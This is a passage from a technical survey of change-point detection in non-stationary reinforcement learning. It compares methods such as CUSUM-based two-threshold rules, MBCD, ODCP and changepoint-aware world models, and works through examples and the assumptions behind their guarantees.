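Members of one group may also have changed at different times. The procedure is then designed to estimate the time of the latest change, which Hu and colleagues call a compromise. If nine people changed in week 10 and one in week 20, even a perfect estimate would discard ten weeks of usable data from each of the nine.

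It may not find that answer, because the search still pools data within the group. Suppose half of a group used to respond to prompts with +1 and the other half with −1, and all now respond with 0. A single model fitted to the earlier period also gives 0, so the likelihood ratio shows no change. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the change to be large enough as measured by the pooled fit. The procedure therefore solves the pooling problem for current data but not always for earlier data.

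### Where the search starts

The first guess matters because a natural one, assuming no change and grouping people by their whole record, can fail to separate the groups. It fails in the example above because the average effect over ten weeks is −0.2 in both groups. The two groups in Hu and colleagues' main simulation also have the same average coefficient. Over 50 steps, one group has a coefficient of −0.5 for 35 steps and then +0.5 for 15, while the other has +0.5 for 15 steps and then −0.5 for 35.

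Starting from the last three weeks works better, because the groups then differ by 1. Each person's average still has a standard error of 0.58, so about one person in five is assigned to the wrong group. Adding more people would not reduce this share, because each would still have only three measurements. With twelve measurements per person, the share would fall to about 4%.

This is why the theorem sets different conditions for the two kinds of starting error. If the guess includes too many old steps, outdated data bias the grouping, so the excess must be small compared with the difference between groups. If it includes too few, the grouping is only noisier, and in theory any fixed fraction of the record is enough. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small fraction of the record for everyone.

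An analyst can also try several starts and several values of K and keep the result with the highest score, which is the sum over subjects of the average log-likelihood per step, minus K log N. Hu and colleagues call the method "multiply robust" because only one start has to be good. This differs from double robustness, since the method does not protect against a wrong transition model.

The penalty K log N looks too small when there are many subjects with short records. If all subjects are alike and the model has a single parameter, sorting them into two groups by chance differences raises the first part of the score by roughly 0.32 N/τ, where τ is the number of valid steps. With 50 subjects and 15 steps, this gain is 1.1, below the penalty of 3.9 for one more group. With the 1,565 interns of the full trial and 15 weeks, the gain would be 33 and the penalty 7.4, so the procedure would find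 groups that don't exist.

### How fast the errors shrink

Let s be the size of the change in a group's parameters. If K is right and the start is good enough, the relative error in the number of valid steps is, with high probability, of order

log²(NT) / (NT s²)

The total number of observations, NT, is in the denominator, so every additional subject helps to date the change. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the smallest detectable change is of order 1/√(NT), compared with 1/√T for a separate search on each subject's record. With 50 subjects, pooling can therefore detect changes about seven times smaller. If N is large enough, the error falls below one time step, and the estimated date is exactly right with probability approaching 1.

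Grouping subjects is harder than locating change points. The difference between groups must be much larger than 1/√T, where T is the length of each record, regardless of the number of subjects N. If T is fixed, adding subjects does not prevent some from being put in the wrong group. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference in difficulty to time steps having a natural order, which subjects lack. A change point divides a sequence in one place, but each subject could belong to any group.

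Later rounds do not improve the rates, so in theory one round of the alternation is enough. More rounds can still help in small samples, where the constants matter.

Several of the theorem's conditions do not hold in the way Hu and colleagues use the method. The states must lie in a bounded range with a transition density that never approaches zero, but the simulations have normally distributed noise. The threshold must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of observations, but it does not when the level is fixed at 1%. The behaviour policy must be constant, but a learner that updates its policy after every batch violates this. This last condition is the most important in practice because, if the transition model is even slightly wrong, a change in policy can look like a change in the dynamics, as in the bottom row of the table for the machine.

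### Simulated groups and interns

In the main simulation, each of the two groups has 25 subjects, and the next state is the coefficient times the product of state and action, plus noise. Hu and colleagues started the procedure from the true change points and from random or empty ones, and selecting by score gave results close to those from the true start. This supports the selection rule, but the test favored it because the true change points were among the starts. In a more realistic run, the procedure started from the last 12 steps for every subject and correctly selected two groups from a range of one to four.

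A learner then used the method from step 50 to step 250, with new data every 25 steps and a possible change every 40 steps on average. At each possible change, each group's coefficient reversed with probability one half. Over 20 replications, the method earned about as much reward as an oracle that knew the groups and change points. Learners that ignored changes over time, differences between groups, or both did significantly worse.

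After each batch, the online version searches only the data since the latest change in any group. When one group changes, the next search therefore also excludes older records from groups that have not changed, which loses part of the benefit of separate change points. This comparison does not isolate the effect of that loss.

In another simulation the coefficients were 0.1 and 0.9, and the same policy is optimal for both. The method still divided the subjects, with an adjusted Rand index of about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect grouping and about 0 is a random one. The learner that ignored all differences did best because it used the most data. The method came close, so reacting to a change that doesn't affect the optimal policy did little harm here.

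The "real data application" mentioned in the paper's abstract is a third simulation, modelled on the Intern Health Study. It has three groups of 50 interns over 26 weeks, with one change in the first group, two in the second and none in the third. When the messages had strong effects, the method found the groups and change dates exactly in most runs, even though both starting guesses, the last 15 and the last 20 weeks, began well before the second group's latest change, about ten weeks from the end. With weak effects, the average error in the number of valid weeks was close to 20%, and the index was only slightly above 0.5. With moderate effects, the results resembled the strong case in runs that chose the right number of groups, K, and the weak case in the others.

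Weak effects are realistic for the interns, because activity messages changed their step counts by a few per cent at most. Their 26-week records are also short for a method whose grouping improves only as records get longer.

### An alternative without groups or change points

*Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments*, by Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025), has the narrower goal of estimating the value of a given policy from recorded data when people differ and conditions change. It uses latent factor models rather than looking for groups and dates. These models represent the differences by unobserved quantities for each person and each time. In the simplest kind, the two-way fixed effects model, a constant for each person and a constant for each time step are added to the part that depends on state and action. The paper illustrates the method with intensive-care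 records.

Such a model suits interns who differ in how much they walk and who all walk less in winter. It needs no threshold and handles a gradual drift as easily as a jump. But its constants shift everyone's outcomes by the same amount whether or not the app sends a prompt. In the example of the twenty people, where the effect of the prompt itself reverses, an additive model would estimate one average effect for both groups and make the same mistake as the pooled test.

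## Detection when the models before and after the change are known

The tests so far analyse recorded data. An agent that is still acting can also choose actions that produce evidence of a change, though it gives up some reward by doing so. This is easiest to study when the agent knows the models before and after the change but not when the change happens. A shop that knows its normal and holiday demand is roughly in this position. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, set out the problem and proposed a simple rule.

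### A hidden model

The two models have the same states and actions. At an unknown step ν, the transition probabilities change from P_0 to P_1 and the expected rewards from r_0 to r_1. The objective is to maximise the agent's expected discounted reward over the whole period. In the Bayesian version, if the change has not yet happened, it happens at the next step with known probability ρ.

The agent sees the state of the process but not which model is in force. The problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent acts on a belief, here the probability p that the change has already happened. An optimal policy specifies an action for every combination of state and belief. Because beliefs form a continuum, finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation even with few states, and more with several possible new models, when the belief becomes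 a list of probabilities. The advantage of an exact solution is that it accounts correctly for the value of information, so the agent will accept less reward now if the evidence it gains will improve later decisions by more.

A cheaper approach is to follow π_0, the best policy for the old model, while a detector runs, and to switch to π_1, the best policy for the new model, when the detector raises an alarm. With a prior on the change point, the natural detector is Shiryaev's statistic:

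S_n = (1 + S_{n−1}) / (1 − ρ) · P_1(s_n | s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) / P_0(s_n | s_{n−1}, a_{n−1})

This statistic is the odds that the change has happened, divided by ρ. Without a prior, the agent can use CUSUM or the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which is the same formula with ρ set to zero.

Banerjee and colleagues also give a formulation without a prior. The agent maximises its reward when the change happens at the start, subject to a minimum reward if no change ever happens. One reason for this formulation is that ordinary discounting gives more weight to the steps before the change, so it barely penalises a slow detector.

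### How the policy sets the delay

The weakness of the cheap approach is that π_0 may produce little evidence. For a detector with threshold b, the delay is about b/I(π), where I(π) is the information per step under policy π:

I(π) = Σ_{s,a} μ(s) π(a | s) D(P_1(· | s, a) ‖ P_0(· | s, a))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions of the next state, and μ(s) is the long-run share of time the process spends in state s under the new model. Russo and Proutiere (2021) derived this formula in *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems* to help an agent hide a change from an eavesdropper.

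For example, suppose a machine can run at two speeds. Running slowly earns a reward of 1 per step and running fast earns 1.2, but the machine breaks down more often at high speed. A repair takes one step, earns nothing and always succeeds. At the change, better parts make the machine more reliable at both speeds.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breakdown, before / after | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.20 |
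| Average reward per step, before / after | 0.870 / 0.909 | 0.800 / 1.000 |
| Divergence while running | 0.011 | 0.193 |
| Share of time running, after | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Information per step | 0.0099 | 0.161 |
| Delay for a threshold of 6.9 | 697 steps | 43 steps |

Running slowly is best before the change, but it is 16 times less informative than running fast, which is best after the change. An agent that runs slowly until the alarm loses 0.091 units of reward a step during the delay, or about 63 in total. An agent that always runs fast avoids this loss but loses 0.070 a step before the change, so it earns more overall only if the change arrives within about the first 900 steps.

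### The two-threshold rule

Banerjee and colleagues propose to seek information only when there is some reason for suspicion. The rule has a lower threshold B and an upper threshold A:

1. While the statistic is at or below B, the agent follows π_0.
2. While it is between B and A, the agent follows an informative policy, which takes the action with the largest divergence in each state. If the statistic falls back to B or below, the agent returns to π_0.
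3. Once it exceeds A, the agent adopts π_1 for good.

If the thresholds are equal, this rule is the same as the single-threshold rule. In both rules, the designer can choose the thresholds to maximize total reward instead of to meet a target false-alarm rate.

Suppose the agent uses the CUSUM statistic for the two-speed machine, with B = 0.4 and A = 6.9. At low speed, a running step without a breakdown adds 0.057 and a breakdown subtracts 0.405. Starting from zero, seven running steps without a breakdown take the statistic just past B, and the agent switches to high speed. There the increments are 0.470 and −0.916, so a few more steps are usually enough to tell whether the change has happened. Before the change, the agent runs fast in about 19% of its running steps, which loses 0.016 units of reward a step. After the change, the alarm comes in about 60 steps, and the agent loses only about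 2 units of reward because it runs fast for most of that time. The two-threshold rule therefore earns more reward than the single-threshold rule if the change comes within roughly the first 3,800 steps. For later changes, a higher B would be better.

The timing of the fast steps matters as well as their number. If the agent ran fast in a random 19% of its running steps, it would give up the same amount of reward before the change, but detection would take about 170 steps.

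The informative policy is not always the most informative one possible, because it chooses each action only for what that action reveals. An action that reveals nothing itself may lead to a state where other actions reveal a lot. Russo and Proutiere account for this by treating the divergence as a cost in an MDP and solving for the policy that reveals least. Treating the divergence as a reward instead gives the policy that reveals most.

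The rule can also fail completely when the change is dormant under π_0. In the machine whose patches improve, π_0 never patches, so CUSUM stays at zero and the agent never probes. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic grows by one at each step that provides no evidence, so it passes B after about B steps, and the agent then tries patching. A single-threshold rule with the same statistic would adopt π_1 after about A steps whether or not anything had changed. Banerjee and colleagues offer the two statistics as alternatives, but for dormant changes the choice determines whether the agent ever probes.

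They do not prove that two thresholds are optimal. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) supports the shape of the rule in a related problem, where each observation of a two-state process carries a penalty. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to observe more often when a change seems more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) likewise replaces the full belief with a detection statistic, using CUSUM as an input to Q-learning.

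Lubenia and Banerjee (2025) give a stronger guarantee in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*. At each step, the observer chooses between a cheap experiment and a more informative, costly one. It starts with the costly experiment, switches to the cheap one when the statistic falls below zero, and switches back when the statistic recovers or after a set number of cheap observations. The user can limit the costly experiment to any positive share of the time before the change. The worst-case delay is still within a constant of the delay from always using the costly experiment, and this constant does not grow as the user makes false alarms rarer.

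The cap on less informative observations would also protect against dormant changes, since it returns the observer to the informative experiment even when there is no evidence of a change. But the theorem assumes independent observations. In an MDP, an action also affects the next state, so the result does not carry over directly.

### The inventory simulations

Banerjee and colleagues tested their rule on a warehouse that orders stock each period to meet random demand. Demand follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2 before the change and a uniform distribution with a much higher mean after it. Each unit costs 1 to order and 5 to hold, and each unit of unmet demand costs between 100 and 300. The probability ρ was 0.01 and the discount factor 0.99. The table gives average discounted costs over 1,000 runs. The oracle is given the change point, and the POMDP column shows the cost of an approximate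 solution from a solver that exploits the visible part of the state.

| Capacity, cost of unmet demand | Oracle | Single threshold | Two thresholds | Approximate POMDP | Information under π_0 / maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 4,688 | 2.56 / 8.45 |
| 20, 200 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 | 5,144 | 2.56 / 8.45 |
| 20, 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 5,325 | 3.24 / 8.45 |
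| 10, 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 2,677 | 1.17 / 1.72 |
| 10, 200 | 2,445 | 2,902 | 2,728 | 2,876 | 1.42 / 1.72 |
| 10, 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 3,020 | 1.61 / 1.72 |

The second threshold removed between 29% and 43% of the excess cost over the oracle. The gain was larger in the bigger warehouse, where π_0 was much less informative than the best alternative. The rule also beat the POMDP solver in every row. An exact POMDP solution would have done at least as well as the rule, so the solver's worse results must come from its approximation.

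The simulations tested very obvious changes. With a threshold of 6.9, an information number of 2.56 implies a delay of about three periods, and 8.45 implies one. The rule saved money because each period of unmet demand was very expensive. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about subtle changes that take hundreds of steps to detect, where the choice of policy has more time to matter but probing also costs more.

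### When to switch

Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, put the single-threshold approach on a firmer footing. Their agent switches once from π_0 to π_1, and they compare it with a controller that sees the change happen. They assume that the process soon forgets its starting state and that the discount factor is close to 1. If τ is the time of the switch, the regret is then approximately

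c_early · E[(ν − τ)⁺] + c_late · E[(τ − ν)⁺]

where (x)⁺ is x if positive and zero otherwise. The constant c_early is the loss per step from using π_1 under the old model, and c_late is the loss from using π_0 under the new one. For the two-speed machine, these are 0.070 and 0.091. An agent that switches too early never switches back, so it pays c_early until the real change arrives. With ρ = 0.001, that takes 1,000 steps on average, and a false alarm costs as much as 765 steps of delay. This gives the designer a principled way to set the threshold.

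Dahlin and colleagues proved that the best rule for this approximate regret is to switch when the belief p exceeds a threshold that depends on the current state. Ford, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Exactly Optimal Quickest Change Detection of Markov Chains*, considered the same kind of cost and concluded that the same threshold is optimal for all states.

These results conflict, and a simple case favours the first. Suppose an agent always patches the machine whose patches may have improved. While the machine is working, the next step gives no evidence about whether they have, because breakdowns are equally likely under both models. When the machine is broken, the next step shows whether a patch succeeded, and a failure could prevent a false alarm. So at the same belief that the change has happened, it can be right to switch when the machine is working but wait when it is broken.

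Ford and colleagues also warn that the belief in a change can move towards certainty when nothing has changed. The assumed ρ raises this belief at every step, even without evidence. This can happen if the old and new models are so similar that evidence against a change accumulates more slowly than the prior raises the belief, which is log(1/(1 − ρ)) per step. At low speed, the two-speed machine yields 0.0106 of such evidence per step before the change, so an assumed ρ of 0.02 would be enough to cause the false belief. Ford and colleagues suggest setting ρ lower than the designer believes it to be.

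In simulations by Dahlin and colleagues, switching policies when the change was detected gave a total cost less than 0.7% higher than when the change was observed directly in small random MDPs, and at most about 3.4% higher in the inventory problem. These small percentages are weak evidence that an informative policy is unnecessary, because the discount factor was 0.999 and far more ordinary costs accumulated around the same few periods of delay than in the earlier simulations. The excess costs in the two sets of simulations differ much less than the percentages do. For a warehouse of capacity 10, the excess was between 73 and 470, compared with 283 to 457 for the single-threshold rule in the earlier simulations.

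### Monitoring rewards instead of states

When there are many states, estimating the transition probabilities may be impractical. Chen and colleagues therefore apply CUSUM to the rewards. Their agent learns a policy by Q-learning, records the mean μ_0 and standard deviation σ_0 of its rewards over a reference period, and then computes

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + R_n − μ_0 − ησ_0)

This version detects an increase in reward, and a mirrored version detects a decrease. The parameter η sets how large a shift in the mean the agent will tolerate, in standard deviations. The test does not require likelihoods. The agent again uses two thresholds, and when the test statistic is between them, it follows an informative policy and stops updating its Q-values.

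In the inventory problem, Chen and colleagues found that the same informative policy, keeping the warehouse full, works for every change in demand they tried. A nearly empty warehouse can sell only what it has, so a rise in demand may not show up in sales. The table gives some of the detection delays for a warehouse of capacity 5, with false-alarm rates of about 1% or less.

| Mean demand | η | Delay with a full warehouse | Delay with the learned policy |
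|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1.8 | 0.92 | 96 | 228 |
| 4 to 1.8 | 0.7 | 26 | 53 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 22 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.3 | 19 | 175 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.2 | 63 | 344 |

In all their settings, keeping the warehouse full made detection 1.3 to 9 times faster. The two-threshold learner also earned more reward overall than a single-threshold learner. But the main comparison used η = 0.92 for the fall in demand from 4 to 1.8. Reducing η to 0.7 shortened the learned policy's delay from 228 to 53 (first two rows), a bigger improvement than changing the policy. With a better-tuned detector, the second threshold might have added less. Chen and colleagues also left runs with false alarms out of the averages, so the results don't reflect the harm from those errors.

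A detector that uses only rewards misses any shift in their mean smaller than ησ_0. For the two-speed machine at low speed, the change raises the average reward from 0.870 to 0.909, an increase of 0.12 standard deviations. With η = 0.2, the statistic would keep drifting back to zero, whereas CUSUM on the transitions would detect the change in about 700 steps. The detector also misses changes that affect the spread of the rewards but not their mean, and changes in the transitions that leave the current policy's reward the same, such as the new road that takes the van to an equally good site.

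Rewards can also shift because the agent changes its behaviour. When the agent starts to probe, its average reward usually falls, but the detector still compares it with μ_0 from the old policy. In the two-speed machine, running fast before the change lowers the average reward by 0.070, whereas the change itself raises it by only 0.039 at low speed. A detector for falls in reward could therefore wrongly confirm a change when the agent is only probing, and a detector for rises could react more slowly. A separate baseline for the informative policy would solve this but would require some probing in advance. CUSUM on known transition probabilities avoids the problem because it conditions on the action.

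### When the new model is unknown

Most of these procedures need P_1 to compute the likelihood ratio, the information per step or the state-dependent thresholds. When P_1 is unknown, Banerjee and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood ratio with a GLR statistic, the largest likelihood ratio over all new models that differ from the old one by at least a set amount. For the informative policy, they suggest choosing the action that maximizes the smallest divergence over those models.

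This worst-case rule can fail. Suppose that either the patches or the technician may have changed, but not both. Patching and calling the technician each reveal only their own kind of change, so the smallest divergence is zero for both repairs. The rule therefore ranks them equally, although alternating between them would detect either kind of change.

If the agent has a finite list of possible new models, it can do much better. In *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023), the agent estimates the new model from a window of recent observations and usually takes the most informative action for that estimate. It occasionally takes a random action instead, because some actions cannot distinguish between the candidates. As false alarms become rarer, the delay approaches that of an agent that knows the new model from the start, provided that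 the random actions also become rare. If the agent kept taking random actions 10% of the time, detection would take roughly 11% longer. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for choosing which of several data streams to watch when the distributions are known, and extends the method to unknown distributions where the mean of at least one stream shifts. In both papers, the agent's choices affect what it observes but not the state of the process.

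The last step of the two-threshold rule also fails, because the agent has no π_1 ready to adopt. It has to learn a new policy after the alarm, and a fast alarm leaves it with little data on the new model. It also cannot rely on suspicion of a change to decide when to probe, since it may not know which neglected action has changed. In that case it needs forced exploration on a schedule, even when it sees no sign of a change.

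## Detection with learned dynamics models

An agent that has no models of its environment can learn them and run a detector on the learned models. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) introduces Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), an algorithm that does this with neural networks and handles continuous states and actions. MBCD assumes that the environment moves between an unknown number of contexts, each with its own transition and reward functions, and that old contexts may return. The agent keeps a separate model and policy for each context it has found, so after an alarm it either switches to a stored policy or starts a new one.

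### A model and a statistic for each context

MBCD keeps five neural networks for each context and trains them every 250 steps on the data stored for that context. Given the current state and action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every component of the next state and for the reward. MBCD merges the five predictions into one normal distribution. Its variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance among the five means, so it is larger where the means differ more, usually because there is little training data there.

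Let y_t be the observed next state and reward, p_k the merged prediction of context k, and p_cur that of the current context. MBCD keeps one CUSUM statistic for each stored context:

W_{k,t} = max(0, W_{k,t−1} + log p_k(y_t | s_t, a_t) / p_cur(y_t | s_t, a_t))

For an unseen context there is no model to put in the numerator. Alegre and colleagues use the density that the current model would give to an observation δ standard deviations from its prediction in every component. The increment then simplifies to

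½ (‖z_t‖² − dδ²)

where z_t is the list of prediction errors in units of the predicted standard deviation and d is the number of predicted quantities. The statistic therefore adds up squared prediction error above a fixed allowance. (The printed formula multiplies δ by variances, but the accompanying text describes standard deviations.)

The main experiments use Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, so d is 18 including the reward. Alegre and colleagues set δ = 2 and the alarm threshold h at 100. If the current model is exact, the new-context statistic falls by 27 a step on average. If a change shifts every component by three standard deviations, the statistic rises by 54 a step on average and the alarm comes after about two steps. Smaller changes may never be detected. The statistic tends to grow only if a shift of equal size in all components exceeds 1.7 standard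 deviations, or a shift in a single component exceeds 7.3.

After each step, the agent compares the statistics with the threshold:

1. If none exceeds h, it stays in the current context.
2. If the largest one above h belongs to a stored context, it resumes that context's policy and model.
3. If the largest is the new-context statistic, it creates a new model with an empty data store. The new policy starts as a copy of the last one.

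After a switch, it resets all the statistics. The policies learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, from both real transitions and transitions simulated by the context's model.

### Results and a later comparison

In the 2021 experiments, wind pushed against the robot, a joint failed or reversed, or the target speed changed. The baselines were SAC alone and model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which is equivalent to MBCD with a single context. When the first contexts appeared, MBCD did about as well as MBPO, because it had to learn a new model each time. It gained an advantage when similar contexts returned and it could reuse a stored policy. After training, it performed almost as well as an oracle with no detection delay, even when the context changed every 25 steps. It never distinguished the wind context from the default one, but this reduced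 reward only slightly in the long run.

Alegre and colleagues also compared MBCD with two meta-learning methods, which train a model in advance so that it can adapt from a few observations. When random joints were disabled every 100 steps, MBCD received more reward on average, though its results varied more. In a simulated maze, the meta-learners did poorly once the contexts differed from those in training, while MBCD recovered after a short period of adaptation.

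These tests suited the method. The contexts were few and distinct, and the physics simulator is deterministic, so a well-trained model makes very small errors before a change and much larger ones after it. Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024) later reported a less favourable result in *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. They ran MBCD on Half-Cheetah without its simulated data and found that it gave similar tasks the same label, which lowered its reward.

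A detector can also make the opposite error and find contexts that do not exist. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) uses "context distillation" to remove these spurious contexts from a learned model.

### Detecting changes from states and rewards alone

Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, detect changes without learning a model. Their agent records the state, the reward and the next state at every step and passes these triples to the online Dirichlet change point method (ODCP). ODCP converts them into compositional data (lists of proportions that sum to one). It then looks for a change using a likelihood test based on the Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for proportions, and tests whether a candidate change point is significant by randomly permuting the data.

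The agent keeps one Q-table per context and updates only the table for the context it estimates to be current. If two contexts alternate a hundred times, it still needs only two tables. But ODCP does not identify which context has begun. Padakandla and colleagues assume that the agent is given the order of the contexts in advance, so it moves to the next table at each alarm. If contexts A and B alternate and a false alarm occurs during A, the agent stores A's experience in B's table and, after the next real change, B's experience in A's. The tables stay swapped until the detector makes another error.

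An agent learned by Q-learning with occasional random actions in random MDPs that changed at step 1,000 of 2,000. Its estimates of the change point averaged 987, with a standard deviation of 35. Its total reward was 366, compared with 287 for ordinary Q-learning with a single table. When two contexts alternated over 4,000 steps, the agent's total was 946 and ordinary Q-learning's was 867, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either. The gain was clearer in a simulated traffic junction, where the long-run cost fell from 1,400 to 1,100. An older context detector created more than four models for a single change.

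### When the learner changes and the environment does not

The triples leave out the action. Padakandla and colleagues justify this by assuming that the policy is fixed and the process settles quickly, so that all triples between two changes have the same distribution. Q-learning violates the first assumption because it changes the policy as it learns.

A solar panel with two positions, shade and sun, illustrates the problem. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step the panel is in the sun. At every step, the agent can hold the panel still or turn it, and a turn works 90% of the time. At first the agent acts at random. It then learns to turn the panel from shade to sun and hold it there, but still picks a random action one time in ten. The table gives expected counts for 4,000 steps under each policy.

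| | Random actions | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the sun | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | 3,800 of 4,000 (95%) |
| Moves from shade to sun, any action | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 171 of 200 (85.5%) |
| Moves from shade to sun after a turn | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 171 of 190 (90%) |
| Moves from sun to shade after a turn | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 171 of 190 (90%) |

The panel works as before, but the share of steps that begin and end in the sun rises from 27.5% to 90.7%. A CUSUM that compares the old and new frequencies of the triples gains about 0.91 a step after an abrupt switch of policy, so it crosses a threshold of 6.9 in about eight steps. Conditioning on the state alone still gives a false alarm, because the chance of leaving the shade appears to double. Conditioning on both the state and the action, as MBCD does, removes the false alarm, because a turn succeeds 90% of the time in both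 periods and the likelihood ratio is 1.

ODCP nevertheless estimated the change times well in the random MDPs, perhaps because the policy has less influence on which states the agent visits there. The risk is greater when learning moves the agent into a different part of the state space, as it does in most control problems.

Detectors that use only rewards have the same difficulty, since the panel's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.95. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) assumes a fixed policy when it looks for changes in the reward sequence, although agents use replay while they are still learning. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward-based detector on two agents during training and changed the reward function at episode 20,000. The detector raised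 about 11 alarms per run before the change, then took 251 episodes to detect it.

A simpler version reacted in 104 episodes but raised 298 alarms before the change, or one every 67 episodes. Its short delay is not evidence that it detected the change, because a chance alarm would have occurred roughly as soon. The full detector's alarms are informative because its delay is much shorter than the average gap of about 1,900 episodes between its earlier alarms.

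*Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri) corrects for changes in the policy without a model of the dynamics. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to old data that the current policy would have been likely to produce. The weights can become very uneven over long sequences. In the panel example, the learned policy holds the panel in the sun 1.9 times as often as the random one, so ten such steps in a row receive a weight of 1.9^10, or about 600.

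Dick and colleagues instead let the policy settle before testing for change. Their detector runs no tests during the first 50,000 steps of a task, then compares recent batches of states, actions and rewards with older ones. After an alarm, the agent reruns each stored policy to see whether an old task has returned, because data from a different policy would not be comparable. These steps protect against mistaking a policy change for a task change, but the agent misses any change in the initial phase and may lose reward while it tries unsuitable policies. MBCD can compare its stored models on the same data without running their policies.

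Conditioning on state and action fully solves the problem only if the model is accurate for the states and actions the new policy produces. Suppose the drag on a vehicle equals the square of its speed, and the agent has fitted a straight line to speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line's typical error is 0.075. When the agent learns to drive at 1.5, the line predicts a drag of 1.33 instead of 2.25, an error 12 times the typical one. Five lines fitted to slightly different samples would all have nearly the same error, so their disagreement would barely reveal it. Flexible neural networks tend to disagree more outside their data, but they are not guaranteed to disagree enough to reveal the error.

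Methods that infer the context from recorded data can also confuse a change in the dynamics with a shift in the behaviour policy. *Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics* (2024) reports this problem in the network that infers the context when data are limited.

### What the false-alarm guarantee assumes

Alegre and colleagues set h by the same rule as for CUSUM with known distributions, which gives the nominal false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴³ at a threshold of 100. This guarantee requires p_cur to be the true distribution before the change. With learned models, the average increment of the statistic for context k is

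D(truth ‖ p_cur) − D(truth ‖ p_k)

The statistic therefore tends to grow whenever a stored model predicts better than the current one, even if nothing has changed. A new context's model is least accurate just after the agent creates it. If its predictions are off by one standard deviation in each of the 18 components and an older model's are off by half a standard deviation, the older context's statistic grows by 6.75 per step and crosses the threshold in 15 steps.

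For this reason, MBCD starts its tests only after a warm-up period based on the disagreement among the networks. Alegre and colleagues argue that every method needs a warm-up period, because no method can cope with contexts that change arbitrarily fast. However, a change during the warm-up can corrupt the model that later tests rely on.

A further problem with the new-context statistic is that, given the state and action, its numerator is the same for every possible observation. The numerator is therefore not a probability distribution, and the usual proof does not apply. This hardly matters if the model is exact and its prediction errors are independent and normal, because a standard bound for random walks then gives nearly the same tiny probability of a false alarm. But that bound depends strongly on whether the model predicts its own errors correctly.

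| Actual size of errors, relative to prediction | Bound on the chance that the statistic reaches 100 before returning to zero |
|---|---|
| Equal | about 10⁻⁴³ |
| 1.5 times as large | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.9 times as large | about 0.005 |
| More than twice as large | none, since the statistic climbs steadily |

If the errors are 2.5 times as large as predicted, the statistic grows by about 20 per step and triggers a false alarm after five steps. Raising the threshold to 1,000, the value Alegre and colleagues used in the maze, would delay the alarm by only 45 steps. The figure of 10⁻⁴³ is therefore of little use for a network that is still learning.

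A model that learns quickly can also hide a real change. For example, if a single predicted quantity shifts by four standard deviations and δ = 2, the new-context statistic gains 6.5 a step with a fixed model and reaches the threshold of 100 in about 16 steps. If the model instead corrects a tenth of its remaining error after every step, the gains shrink and total only about 22, so the change is never detected. The model then predicts well again, but it has lost what it learned about the old context, and the data store mixes data from both contexts. MBCD trains only every 250 steps, which usually leaves time to detect a large, abrupt change first, but a gradual change is more likely to go undetected.

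This may not matter for an agent that needs only good predictions. *ε-WM* (2026) describes a model that uses its own prediction error to adapt on a fast and a slow timescale. Its multi-step error was 6.6% to 36.2% lower than that of the best of ten competing models, depending on the dataset and the time since the last change. But such a model does not by itself identify which stored experience is out of date.

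### Keeping the model and discarding the data

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) addresses early prediction error and stale data in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a compact model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. Because the prediction loss changes as the agent learns, a fixed threshold on the loss would raise false alarms. Yang therefore standardises each new loss using the mean and standard deviation of 100 recent values, excluding the latest few. The detector subtracts 0.5 from each standardised loss, adds the result to a running sum, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 8.

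Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot and ran the detector three times. The detector raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms before the change. But all three runs started from the same fully trained agent, so they did not test the detector while an agent was learning fastest.

The moving baseline can also hide a change, because the new losses soon become part of it. If the loss rises permanently by 0.7 standard deviations, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline reaches 8 after 40 values on average. With Yang's moving baseline, the statistic peaks at about 3.5 if one ignores noise and smoothing.

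Yang then compared three responses to a change: carrying on as before, restarting the dynamics model as MBCD does, and keeping the model while deleting all but the latest 10,000 transitions. To keep the detector's delay from affecting the results, Yang triggered each response at the true change point. The table gives the average return per episode over three runs.

| Change | Frames since the change | No response | New dynamics model | Old data deleted |
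|---|---|---|---|---|
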